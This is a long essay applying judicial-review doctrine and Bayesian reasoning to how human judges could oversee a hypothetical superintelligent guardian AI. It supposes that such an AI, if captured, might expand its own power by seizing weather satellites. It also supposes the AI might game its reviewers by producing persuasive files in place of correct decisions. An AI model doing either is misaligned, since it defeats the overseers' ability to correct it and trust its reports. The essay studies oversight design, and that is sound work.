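# How human judges could review a decision-maker far more capable than themselves

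## Judges who know less than the body they review

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully and properly when it made a decision. Most legal systems have some form of it. Someone harmed by the decision brings the case, the public body defends what it did, and judges who took no part in the decision rule on it. If they find a serious fault, they usually set the decision aside and send the matter back for the body to decide again without that fault.

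Lawyers separate the legality of a decision from its merits, and in judicial review judges are supposed to rule only on legality. Suppose a ministry refuses a licence for a chemical plant because it expects the plant to poison a river. Legality covers questions such as whether the statute gave the ministry power over plants of this kind, whether officials heard the company before refusing, whether they considered what the statute required them to consider, and whether their reasons are coherent. Whether refusing was the best thing to do is a question of merits, which the ministry decides.

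A judge who asks whether the ministry's reasons are coherent has to look at the evidence about the river, and the more closely she examines it, the nearer she comes to deciding about the river herself. Courts therefore need a rule for how closely to examine the evidence. This rule, called the standard of review, determines how wrong a decision must be before the court sets it aside.

Under de novo review, the least deferential standard, the court answers the question itself and need not give the first answer any weight. Under the most deferential standard, the court steps in only if no sensible official could have made the same decision. Under the standards in between, the court checks, for instance, whether the official had enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion. The choice of standard can decide the case. Suppose the judge reads everything and thinks the plant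 is probably harmless. The company wins under de novo review, but under the middle standard the ministry wins as long as the evidence of harm was respectable. Under the most deferential standard, the judge hardly needs a view about the river.

Judges can apply several standards of review in one case. They tend to decide questions of law themselves and defer more to officials on facts. From 1984 to 2024, however, American courts also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*.

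### Why courts defer

Deference means giving a decision weight because of who made it, beyond the force of the reasons offered. A judge defers if he cannot follow the ministry's toxicologist but upholds the ministry's refusal anyway, because toxicologists usually know about poisons. If she explains her findings and convinces him, he has not deferred.

The simplest argument for deference is that the official knows more than the judge. A drug regulator employs pharmacologists and statisticians who have spent years on the subject, while a judge may have only legal training and a few weeks to study it.

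A second argument concerns accountability to voters rather than knowledge. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature hands a task to a ministry, and a minister answers for the result. In most countries nobody elects the judge, so her opinion on how much river pollution a society should accept in exchange for jobs has no stronger claim to prevail than the minister's, and arguably a weaker one.

Public bodies also make far more decisions than courts could remake from scratch. A court that reopened every decision would be slow, and it would encourage everyone who lost before an official to try again before a judge.

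### The guardian AI

The body under review here is a hypothetical guardian AI, a superintelligent system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. States have given it a limited public mandate, such as stopping catastrophic risks, and the power to enforce that mandate. The people and states it constrains may appeal to a tribunal of human judges.

Writers on AI have imagined such systems for a quarter of a century. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an "AI nanny" somewhat more intelligent than humans, with worldwide surveillance and a robot force. It would hold back dangerous technologies for at most 200 years and stay open to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, described a "Sysop", "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce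 itself", that would run all the matter in the Solar System under fixed rules of citizenship.

No AI system holds such a role today, and whether anyone could build one that kept to its mandate is an open question. The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, likewise treats superintelligence as a possibility that lawyers would be prudent to think through. He expects advanced AI agents to become subjects of law and to use, produce and enforce it. A guardian AI with a tribunal above it would be both an enforcer and a subject of law.

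Some of the usual arguments for deference apply to this body better than others. The argument from knowledge becomes much stronger. The capability gap is how far the decision-maker outperforms its judges on the questions in dispute. Between a judge and a toxicologist, the gap is real but limited, because the company can hire its own toxicologist, and two experts who disagree about a river can usually show a patient outsider where their reasoning diverges. No human expert could serve as the opposing expert against a superintelligent system.

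The argument from democracy becomes weaker because nobody elects the guardian AI, and any authority it has comes from the states that wrote its mandate. Being right does not give it authority of its own either. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, recalls from political theory that superior knowledge does not by itself confer a right to govern.

The tribunal's workload could be heavy or light. A system that works at machine speed might issue more orders in a day than the tribunal could review in a year, but it might issue very few if its mandate really is confined to catastrophes.

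### The dilemma

In an invented example, the guardian AI was right in 90 out of 100 appeals, each of which depends on a yes-or-no question. The judges, working out the answers for themselves, are right 70% of the time, whether or not the guardian AI was right.

If the judges review de novo and always act on their own view, they will reverse 7 of the 10 wrong decisions, but also 27 of the 90 right ones. The number of right decisions out of 100 will fall from 90 to 70. The people whom the mandate protects will be worse off, even though every judge worked honestly.

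The judges could notice this and decide to uphold everything, which keeps the 90 right answers and the 10 wrong ones. The tribunal then doesn't improve the decisions, and it may do some harm, because each order now carries a human signature that suggests somebody checked it.

Judges can reverse some of the guardian AI's decisions and let others stand. Whether this works depends on whether they reverse the right ones. A tribunal that relies on a general sense of unease will choose badly, but one that can tell even roughly which decisions are more likely to be mistaken can choose better, even though its members still know far less than the AI.

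### What makes review meaningful

"Meaningful" is a word that people attach to human oversight rather freely, so it needs a definition. Review of the guardian AI is meaningful if it meets three conditions:

- it could end in reversal;
- it reverses wrong decisions more often than right ones;
- it does not depend on the reviewed body for all it knows.

The tribunal must be able to reverse the guardian AI's decisions in practice. Even with the legal power to overrule the AI, it fails this test if it cannot enforce its rulings or if no judge would dare to use that power. It does not necessarily fail if it upheld every decision for a year, since the decisions may have been good.

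The condition about wrong and right decisions is that judges must reverse a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones. The judges in the numerical example meet it, reversing 70 per cent of wrong decisions and 30 per cent of right ones. They still made matters worse, because right decisions were so much more common that the judges reversed more right decisions than wrong ones. Review that doesn't meet the definition is therefore only a formality, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the review is worth having.

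Independence of knowledge is the easiest of the three conditions to overlook. If the guardian AI compiles the evidence, explains the science, summarises the other side's objections and answers the judges' questions, the judges may deliberate carefully and still, in effect, only repeat its view. Their approval then shows the losing party only that the guardian AI can present its own case well. The judges may still listen to the guardian AI, but they need at least some evidence that does not come through it.

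Data-protection law has faced a smaller version of this problem for years. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as an automatic refusal of credit. European data-protection authorities don't let organisations avoid this restriction by having a clerk click "approve" at the end of the process. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. To count as involved, a human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

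Britain has since put the idea into statute. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The section does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers may also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying kinds of cases that do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

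The same section sets a lower standard for human involvement in the intelligence services' decisions. A decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Decisions would therefore not count as entirely automated even if an official had that opportunity every day and never took it.

The section also has a rule for the police and other law-enforcement bodies that comes closer to a tribunal's work. They may skip the usual safeguards, such as telling a person about an automated decision and letting her contest it, where national security or a criminal investigation requires it. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is human review after the event, but the reviewer belongs to the body that made the decision.

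Authority to change the outcome corresponds to the condition that reversal be possible, and competence corresponds loosely to the condition that the right cases be reversed. The duty to consider all the relevant data only partly meets the condition of independent knowledge, because it doesn't require any of the data to come from outside the system under review. The legal tests also concern the reviewer's powers and abilities, while the three conditions concern what happens to decisions over a run of cases.

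According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which watches over the EU's own institutions, just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, relays a case in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications but often could not use it because they lacked time, training and clear guidelines, and faced pressure from their own organisation. According to the firm's summary, explanations from the system do not fix this and may even lead people to rely on the system too much.

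British experience looks similar. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, issued draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Its draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations put meaningful human involvement into practice inconsistently.

Regulators mostly respond by trying to prepare reviewers better. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for mandatory training, exercises built on known failures, and instruction on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It also calls for organisations to review their human oversight whenever the system changes, since a new version can make the old training obsolete. This is sensible where a well-trained person with enough time could spot the error. Data-protection law can treat competence as a matter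 of hiring and training because a competent person can check something like a credit score. But on at least some questions, no amount of training would make a human judge competent to check a guardian AI.

### A ban on cooling the sky

An invented case helps separate the questions. A country suffers deadly heat waves and plans to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would cool the ground by sending some sunlight back into space, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. Reducing the sunlight that reaches land and sea can also change where rain falls. The guardian AI predicts that the spraying would make the monsoon fail across a region where a great many people depend on the harvest, and it forbids the project. Its mandate allows it to stop catastrophic risks.

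The country appeals to the tribunal on three questions:

1. Does the mandate cover this? Its lawyers argue that a failed monsoon, however terrible, is a regional disaster and not the kind of catastrophe that the states had in mind. This is a question of law.
2. Is the predicted monsoon failure likely? The country's own climate scientists think not. This is a question of fact, or more exactly of prediction.
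3. Does the risk justify the restriction? People are dying of heat now, and the ban takes away the one remedy that their government believes it can afford. This is a question of value.

The capability gap matters more for some of these questions than for others. Judges are used to interpreting texts like the mandate, which people wrote in human language for purposes they could state. The gap is widest on the monsoon, because the guardian AI may have reached its forecast through a model of the atmosphere that no climate scientist can follow. It is unclear what it would even mean to be more capable at weighing deaths from heat against the risk of famine, or who would count as the expert.

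In court, the three questions overlap. Whether a failed monsoon is a "catastrophic risk" depends partly on how many harvests would fail with it, which is a prediction. The question about value also depends partly on prediction, since nobody can say whether a danger justifies a ban without some idea of how large the danger is. Judges who accept the guardian AI's forecast because they cannot check it will therefore let it influence their answers to the other two questions as well.

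## What a less accurate judge can add

Judges who cannot check the monsoon forecast can still form an opinion about it after hearing the country's scientists and reading what they can follow. The value of that opinion depends on how often the judge is right, how often the guardian AI is right, and whether the two tend to be wrong in the same cases. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a paper on people who decide with an AI's advice, points out that someone less accurate than the AI can improve her results by always following it. Apart from ethical and legal reasons, it is then hard to explain why she should take part at all.

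All figures below are hypothetical unless they come from a named study.

### When the judge disagrees

Suppose the guardian AI answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge working alone answers 80% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the judge is no more likely to be wrong when the guardian AI is wrong than when it is right.

Out of 10,000 decisions, the guardian AI gets 9,900 right and 100 wrong. The judge disagrees with 1,980 of the right ones (20%) and 80 of the wrong ones (80%), so the AI is wrong in about 4% of their 2,060 disagreements. If she reversed the AI every time they disagreed, she would correct 80 errors and create 1,980 new ones. The final answer would always be her own, so accuracy would fall from 99% to 80%.

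Her opinion does carry information. Before she looks at a decision, the chance that it is wrong is 1%. Her disagreement raises that to about 4%, and her agreement lowers it to about 0.25%. Her disagreement is therefore a good reason to look at the case again, but not to reverse the decision, which is still about 96% likely to be right.

### How strong the evidence must be

The same calculation gives a rule for any kind of evidence. Suppose a sign of error appears in a share *a* of the wrong decisions and a share *b* of the right ones. Among the 10,000 decisions, it appears in 100 × *a* wrong ones and 9,900 × *b* right ones. Reversing every decision with this sign reduces the number of errors only if 100 × *a* is larger than 9,900 × *b*, so *a* must be more than 99 times *b*.

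The likelihood ratio, *a* ÷ *b*, is how many times as often a piece of evidence turns up when a decision is wrong as when it is right. The judge's disagreement alone has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4. For that ratio to exceed 99, she would have to be right more than 99% of the time, which would make her more accurate than the guardian AI.

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If wrongly upholding a decision costs ten times as much as wrongly reversing one, the threshold falls to 9.9, and a judge who is right in 91% of cases would pass it. In general, the judge should reverse if

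likelihood ratio > (right decisions ÷ wrong decisions) × (cost of wrongly reversing ÷ cost of wrongly upholding).

For the judge who is right 80% of the time, disagreement alone would justify a reversal only if wrongly upholding a decision were at least about 25 times as bad as wrongly reversing one.

If instead wrongly lifting the ban on spraying is ten times as bad as wrongly upholding it, the threshold rises to 990. A body whose mandate is to stop catastrophes will produce many cases like this.

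A tribunal might side with whoever describes the largest disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should assess extreme risks, defends the principle that a larger possible disaster justifies action at a lower probability. It considers the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough, and replies that the objection has little force when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The tribunal would therefore need evidence for the cost ratio as well as for the error.

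A judge may also be much more reliable on some points than her overall accuracy suggests. Suppose she can confidently recognise one kind of fault, such as a forecast that used rainfall data from the wrong region, and finds it in 20% of wrong decisions but only 0.1% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 200. If she reverses decisions only when she finds this fault, she corrects 20 errors and creates about 10, so the total falls from 100 to about 90. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applies a similar idea in a statistical model that combines human and machine judgments using the confidence behind each, and estimates how closely the two are correlated.

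### Which decisions reach the tribunal

So far the judge has looked at every decision. A tribunal hears only the decisions that somebody appeals, which changes the calculation a great deal. Shavell (1995) argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistakes. People often have a good idea when a court has wronged them. If they appeal more often than others, the higher court spends its time where errors are more common, at low cost. The argument also explains why legal systems leave disappointed litigants to start appeals.

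Suppose that in the same 10,000 decisions, 60 of the 100 wronged parties appeal, along with 99 of the 9,900 who were treated rightly. The tribunal now has 159 cases, and the guardian AI was wrong in 38% of them. The same judge, right 80% of the time, reverses 48 of the 60 wrong decisions and about 20 of the 99 right ones. Total errors fall from 100 to about 72, and accuracy rises from 99% to about 99.3%.

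An appeal is itself evidence that the decision was wrong, even though the judge knows no more than before. Wronged parties appeal 60% of the time and others 1% of the time, so an appeal has a likelihood ratio of 60. The judge's disagreement then needs a ratio of only 99 ÷ 60, or 1.65, and it has a ratio of 4.

Hearing cases also takes time and money. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) presents a later model in which a full appeal costs $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. A full appeal is then worth its cost only if the chance of reversal is at least 40%. For cases that are neither hopeless nor strong, a $20,000 preliminary review can be worthwhile, because the court goes on to a full hearing only if the case looks promising. Shavell noted that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, and suggested that a preliminary stage could avoid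 much of the expense of hearing them.

In his model, every reversal counts as a benefit, on the assumption that reversals tend to correct errors. This is reasonable when the higher court is at least as able as the lower one. But 20 of the 68 reversals in the example above are mistakes, so a tribunal less able than the guardian AI could not measure its own usefulness by the number of decisions it overturned.

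### Whether the wronged know it

The improvement depends on wronged parties appealing far more often than rightly treated ones. If 990 of the rightly treated parties appealed instead of 99, the judge would wrongly reverse 198 decisions, and total errors would rise to 250. With 60 wronged parties appealing, review causes more errors than it corrects once more than 240 (about 2.4%) of the 9,900 rightly treated parties appeal.

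Fees discourage weak appeals in ordinary courts, but they would hardly discourage a country that has lost its only affordable defence against heat. Its government would probably appeal whether or not it thought the forecast was wrong.

What the losing party knows also varies with the subject. If the guardian AI closes a laboratory for growing a dangerous virus, the laboratory knows whether it had the virus. A government knows whether the guardian AI has misread the planned quantity of particles, but nobody in that government knows whether the monsoon would have failed. Its scientists' doubts about the forecast may come from the same limits that prevent the judges from following it. On such questions, parties who were wronged may appeal no more often than parties who were not. An appeal then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the judge's threshold returns to 99.

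Economists have also questioned the theory behind the argument. In Shavell's 1995 model, only people with a legitimate grievance appeal. Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected soon afterwards that this would not hold if appeal judges behaved rationally. A judge who knew that only wronged parties appealed could reverse every decision without reading it. Once people noticed, everybody would appeal, and an appeal would no longer indicate an error. Shavell's model avoids this because its judges consider only what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the appeal. A tribunal could do the same by requiring some independent sign of error in every case, even when the appeal itself seems to indicate one.

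### When the judge sees only the guardian AI's file

The judge in the example had her own way of reaching an answer. Suppose instead that everything she reads comes from the guardian AI. When the AI makes a mistake, her file contains the same mistake, along with the best available argument for it. She now catches only 6 of the 60 wrong decisions and still reverses 20 of the right ones because they look odd to her, so total errors rise from 100 to about 114.

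To break even, she would have to catch about 20 of the 60, or 33%. In the last column below, each wrongly upheld decision counts as ten errors.

| What the judge does on appeal | Wrong decisions reversed (of 60) | Right decisions reversed (of 99) | Total errors | Errors, with wrongly upheld ones counted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Decides from independent evidence | 48 | 20 | 72 | 540 |
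| Breaks even | 20 | 20 | 100 | 820 |
| Decides from the guardian AI's file | 6 | 20 | 114 | 960 |

A judge who catches between 20% and 33% of the guardian AI's wrong decisions still reverses them at a higher rate than the right ones, but she does more harm than good if wrongly reversing a decision is as bad as wrongly upholding one. If she catches only 6 of the 60 wrong decisions, she reverses wrong decisions at half the rate of right ones (a likelihood ratio of one half), so her disagreement is evidence that the guardian AI was right. Even then, she slightly reduces the total harm if wrongly upholding a decision is ten times as bad as wrongly reversing one, though the judge with independent evidence reduces it far more.

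The result also depends on the 20 wrong reversals. A judge who relies on the file may trust it and reverse almost nothing, which does little harm or good. Whether she does more good than harm depends on the ratio between her two reversal rates. In this example, her rate for wrong decisions has to be at least 1.65 times her rate for right ones.

Two recent papers model the same problem from the side of the person who receives an AI's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It assumes that she ignores the overlap and treats the AI's answer as fresh evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. If the overlap is less than half, the advice improves her decisions however weak the AI is. With more overlap, a weak AI's advice makes her decisions worse, and the AI has to be stronger for its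 advice to help. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) finds that a more capable AI can also make such a person less accurate, because she counts the shared evidence twice. A judge makes this mistake if she reads the guardian AI's summary, reaches the same conclusion and takes the agreement as confirmation.

### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

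A less accurate person can improve on a machine's judgments if she is right where it is wrong. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* derives, under certain assumptions, a precise condition for a human paired with a machine to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. The condition depends on how accurate each of them is and how strongly their judgments are correlated. Low accuracy can therefore be acceptable in a judge who errs on different cases from the guardian AI.

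Experiments suggest that people's errors often fall in the same places. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in 47% of the cases where it was wrong and 29% of those where it was right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the tribunal's judges reversed at these rates in the example with 159 appeals, they would correct 28 errors and create 29. The comparison is rough because the tiebreakers saw only questions on which a person and the AI had disagreed, which were probably harder than average.

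Showing people the AI's answer did not solve the problem in that study. People who received it as advice after answering for themselves rejected 80% of the wrong answers but also 66% of the right ones. They mostly stuck to their first opinion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants faced 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing its outputs raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right but did not clearly improve it when the AI was wrong. In those cases, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

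The results are better in a task closer to a court's daily work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond. People working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. Less able reviewers can evidently catch a more able system's errors when they have something definite to check, and they have much less to check when forecasting a monsoon.

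According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes limits on the volume of AI output in dangerous fields, human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so checking can require more resources as an AI improves. A judge who sampled decisions at random would find one error in a hundred and might stop expecting any. Appeals help with this too, because more than one in three decisions in the tribunal's 159 cases is wrong.

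How much additional judges strengthen the evidence depends on how independent they are. If four independent judges, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, all disagree with the guardian AI, their ratios multiply to 256, well above 99. But judges who have heard the same witnesses and attended similar law schools are not independent, and if they all err together, four of them provide no more evidence than one.

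Replacing the extra judges with other AI systems has the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked at rough numerical estimates by about 15 small models. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging would have shrunk their bias almost fourfold, but on three of the four sets of questions it shrank the bias by at most about 4%.

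Requiring unanimity does not reliably help either. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), groups of AI helpers could override another model's answer. Among the more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides replaced a wrong answer with a right one when seven of eight had to agree, but 54% did when all eight had to agree. The unanimous overrides came from only five questions, so the drop may be due to chance, but unanimity did not bring the near-certainty that multiplying the ratios would suggest.

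### Who establishes the 99 per cent

Every threshold above depends on knowing how accurate the guardian AI is. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge needs a likelihood ratio of 9 when the AI is 90% accurate and 999 when it is 99.9% accurate. If the guardian AI supplies the accuracy figure itself, it effectively sets the standard of review for its own decisions.

An outside body could compile a track record, but it would need many decisions with known outcomes. Even 300 checked decisions without a mistake would only just support the claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the error rate is below 1%. With preventive orders, it may never become clear whether the order was needed. If the country obeys the ban and the monsoon arrives on time, the ban may have saved the harvest, or the harvest may never have been in danger.

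The people who check the answers also make mistakes. In the study of small language models, an audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong. Nobody could use a key with that many errors to tell a system that errs 1% of the time from one that errs 3%.

The guardian AI's overall accuracy may also differ from its accuracy on the kind of case under appeal. It could be right 99.9% of the time about viruses and 85% of the time about rainfall, and average 99% if few of its cases were about rainfall. The country appealing against the ban needs to know how accurate the guardian AI is on forecasts like this one. There may be no such figure if it has never before had to predict the effects of spraying particles.

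### How review changes the first decision

Review can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argues that the threat of appeal leads decision-makers to decide better in the first place. If they want to prevent appeals and can foresee which decisions would provoke them, they avoid those decisions, and the courts benefit without hearing many appeals.

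Dragu and Board (2015), in *On Judicial Review in a Separation of Powers System*, reach a similarly hopeful result for courts that know less than the government they review. In their model, review by non-experts can lead to better-informed policies by increasing the information available to policymakers. The judges also have their own reasons to use their power in a way that respects expertise. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, studies what such judges can learn from the quality of an agency's explanation.

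These results apply to the guardian AI only if it cares about avoiding reversal and would otherwise have failed to learn or use something useful. A ministry may skip an expensive study unless it expects to defend its decision in court, but the guardian AI may already have done every study it could think of. It might still lack facts that only the affected country holds, such as how many villages have already dug wells.

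Judges must also be harder to satisfy with a wrong decision than with a right one. A superintelligent system could probably predict their reactions very well. If they mainly reverse wrong decisions, the system can most easily avoid reversal by deciding correctly, but if they mainly reverse decisions with unconvincing files, it has an incentive to produce convincing files instead.

### Cases about the guardian AI's own power

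In the calculations so far, the guardian AI's errors occur at random. They could also have a common cause, such as a fault in its training or a group of people who have secretly gained control of it. Lawyers call the second problem "capture" when private interests gain control of a public agency.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to include this kind of risk. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated the chance on condition that the argument is sound. The full probability is

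P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. They concede that nobody can estimate these inputs accurately, but crude guesses are enough to show that the original figure was far too low.

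For the guardian AI, let X be a wrong decision and A mean that the system is sound. Suppose it errs once in a million decisions when sound, and there is a 1% chance that it is not sound. A captured system might still decide questions about viruses and rainfall correctly, since whoever controls it gains nothing from mistakes there. But suppose it would decide questions about its own power wrongly 90% of the time. The chance of error on those questions is then about 0.9%, roughly nine thousand times the one-in-a-million rate. If wrongly overruling the system is as bad as wrongly deferring to it, the judge needs a likelihood ratio of about 110 to justify overruling it, instead of nearly a million.

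More accuracy in ordinary cases hardly changes this result, because almost all of the 0.9% comes from the possibility of capture. A good record also does little to rule out capture if a captured system would have behaved well in those cases too.

Judges might not recognise capture, however. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of how American courts came to supervise agencies, reports that judges had difficulty identifying and correcting captured agencies. Review often came years after the agency had acted.

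*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) suggests what judges might look at instead of the science. Its main example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider would be able to make black holes in the foreseeable future. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider could. CERN's next report, in 2003, argued that any black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned that argument a year later, and CERN moved to a third. All five members of CERN's later safety group came from its own theory division.

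A judge can look for reasons to doubt the experts without following the physics. Johnson, who does not conclude that the collider was dangerous, proposes that courts examine the experts' interests, the culture of their organisation and the complexity of their argument. Complexity matters because a long chain of judgment calls leaves more room for bias than a simple proof. Courts can also compare what the experts say in defence of the experiment with what they say elsewhere.

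She could similarly ask whether an order increases the guardian AI's power, and whether the AI's reasons for it changed after someone challenged them. Such signs justify reversing an order only if they are sufficiently more common among wrong orders than among right ones. With no known cases of capture to study, the tribunal would have to guess how much more common they are.

Wrong refusals and wrong approvals have different consequences here too. Suppose the guardian AI claims that its mandate lets it take over every weather satellite, including those that supply the country's own climate scientists. If the tribunal wrongly refuses, the guardian AI loses time, and perhaps some warning of a disaster, until the states that wrote the mandate agree to extend it. If the tribunal wrongly approves, the tribunal may lose the only rainfall data that don't come through the guardian AI, which it needs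 to notice later mistakes.

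## Questions of law: who decides what the mandate means

The guardian AI may take over weather satellites, or forbid a country to spray particles into the sky, only if the states meant the wording of the mandate to allow it. Courts that review public bodies constantly face this kind of question, because an agency normally has only the powers that a statute gives it. American courts have tried two nearly opposite ways of answering it within forty years, and researchers have counted how often agencies won under each.

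### Deference to a reasonable reading

The Clean Air Act, an American law on air pollution, requires permits for new or modified "stationary sources". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole plant as one source, as if it stood inside a bubble. A company could then install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. Congress had not made clear whether a source was a plant or a machine. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron U. S. A. v. Natural Res. Def. Council* (1984), the justices upheld the EPA's reading and gave courts a test with two steps:

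1. Using all the ordinary tools of interpretation, the court asks whether Congress directly addressed the precise question. If it did, the court applies that answer.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court asks only whether the agency's reading is a permissible one. If so, the court accepts it, even if it would have read the statute differently.

The justices reasoned that filling gaps in a statute involves policy, and that judges "are not experts in the field" and belong to neither political branch (the National Constitution Center reproduces the passage). An agency answers to a president, who answers to voters. Later decisions based the doctrine on a presumption that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it wants the agency to decide what the statute means.

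An agency could also change its interpretation of a statute, and courts had to accept the new one if it was reasonable. After a 2005 decision, the new interpretation could replace one that a court had already adopted, unless the court had held that the statute was unambiguous.

*Skidmore* respect, named after a 1944 case, is an older and weaker rule than *Chevron* deference. The judge interprets the statute herself and decides how much weight to give the agency's view based on how thoroughly the agency studied the question, whether its reasoning is valid and whether it has kept to the same view over time. The agency's opinion then has "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The judge can therefore reject a reading she finds reasonable but not the best, which *Chevron* would require her to accept.

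### What replaced *Chevron*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion is mostly about the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how courts review agencies. Section 706 of the Act requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The section sets deferential tests for an agency's factual findings and policy choices but none for its reading of the law, a difference Roberts took to be deliberate.

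Roberts also rejected the idea that an ambiguous statute has several acceptable readings. In cases that involve no agency, judges look for the best reading of an ambiguous statute, and he saw no reason to do otherwise when an agency is a party: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." Judges may still consult the agency's view, which can be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

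His opinion makes an exception, important for a guardian AI, for statutes whose best reading is that Congress left a choice to the agency. Congress may have told the agency to define a term or "fill up the details" of a scheme, or used flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then decides for itself how far the agency's discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits, but it leaves the choice to the agency.

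### Skill and assignment

Roberts gave two reasons for leaving interpretation to judges. The first is that judges are skilled at it, whereas "agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Courts do." The second is that the Constitution and the Act of 1946 give courts the task of deciding what the law means, even if somebody else could do it better.

Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought the skill argument was wrong even for human agencies. She argued that judges have already used their legal skills at *Chevron*'s first step, and that the remaining questions are ones such as when a polymer of amino acids counts as a "protein", whether the western gray squirrels of Washington State are a "distinct" population, and how many flights over the Grand Canyon are compatible with restoring its "natural quiet". She called it "malarkey" to suppose that courts have a special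 competence in such matters and agencies have none. Roberts replied that judges do not decide technical questions blindly, since the parties know the subject and the agency explains its view.

The skill argument fails altogether against a guardian AI. Suppose the AI has studied every draft of the mandate and every speech in the negotiations, and predicts better than any lawyer how the states would have answered a question they never discussed. If Roberts is right that every statute has a single best meaning, the AI will find that meaning more often than the judges will. The skill argument would then imply that the AI should interpret its own mandate.

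If Kagan is right that a law's words sometimes don't settle a question and leave a choice of policy, the guardian AI's greater skill at reading them does not help with that choice. She would give the choice to the agency partly because it answers to an elected president, but the guardian AI does not answer to one.

The assignment argument holds even if the decision-maker interprets the mandate better than the judges do, provided that somebody has assigned the interpretation to the judges. American judges can point to section 706, but the tribunal has only what the states put in the mandate. Even section 706 left room for dispute. Kagan observed that it prescribes no standard for questions of law, and that a judge who asks whether a reading is reasonable has also decided a question of law. States that want the tribunal to interpret the mandate afresh should therefore say so in the text.

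### How well AI systems read law

It is unsettled whether a machine can read law better than judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not.

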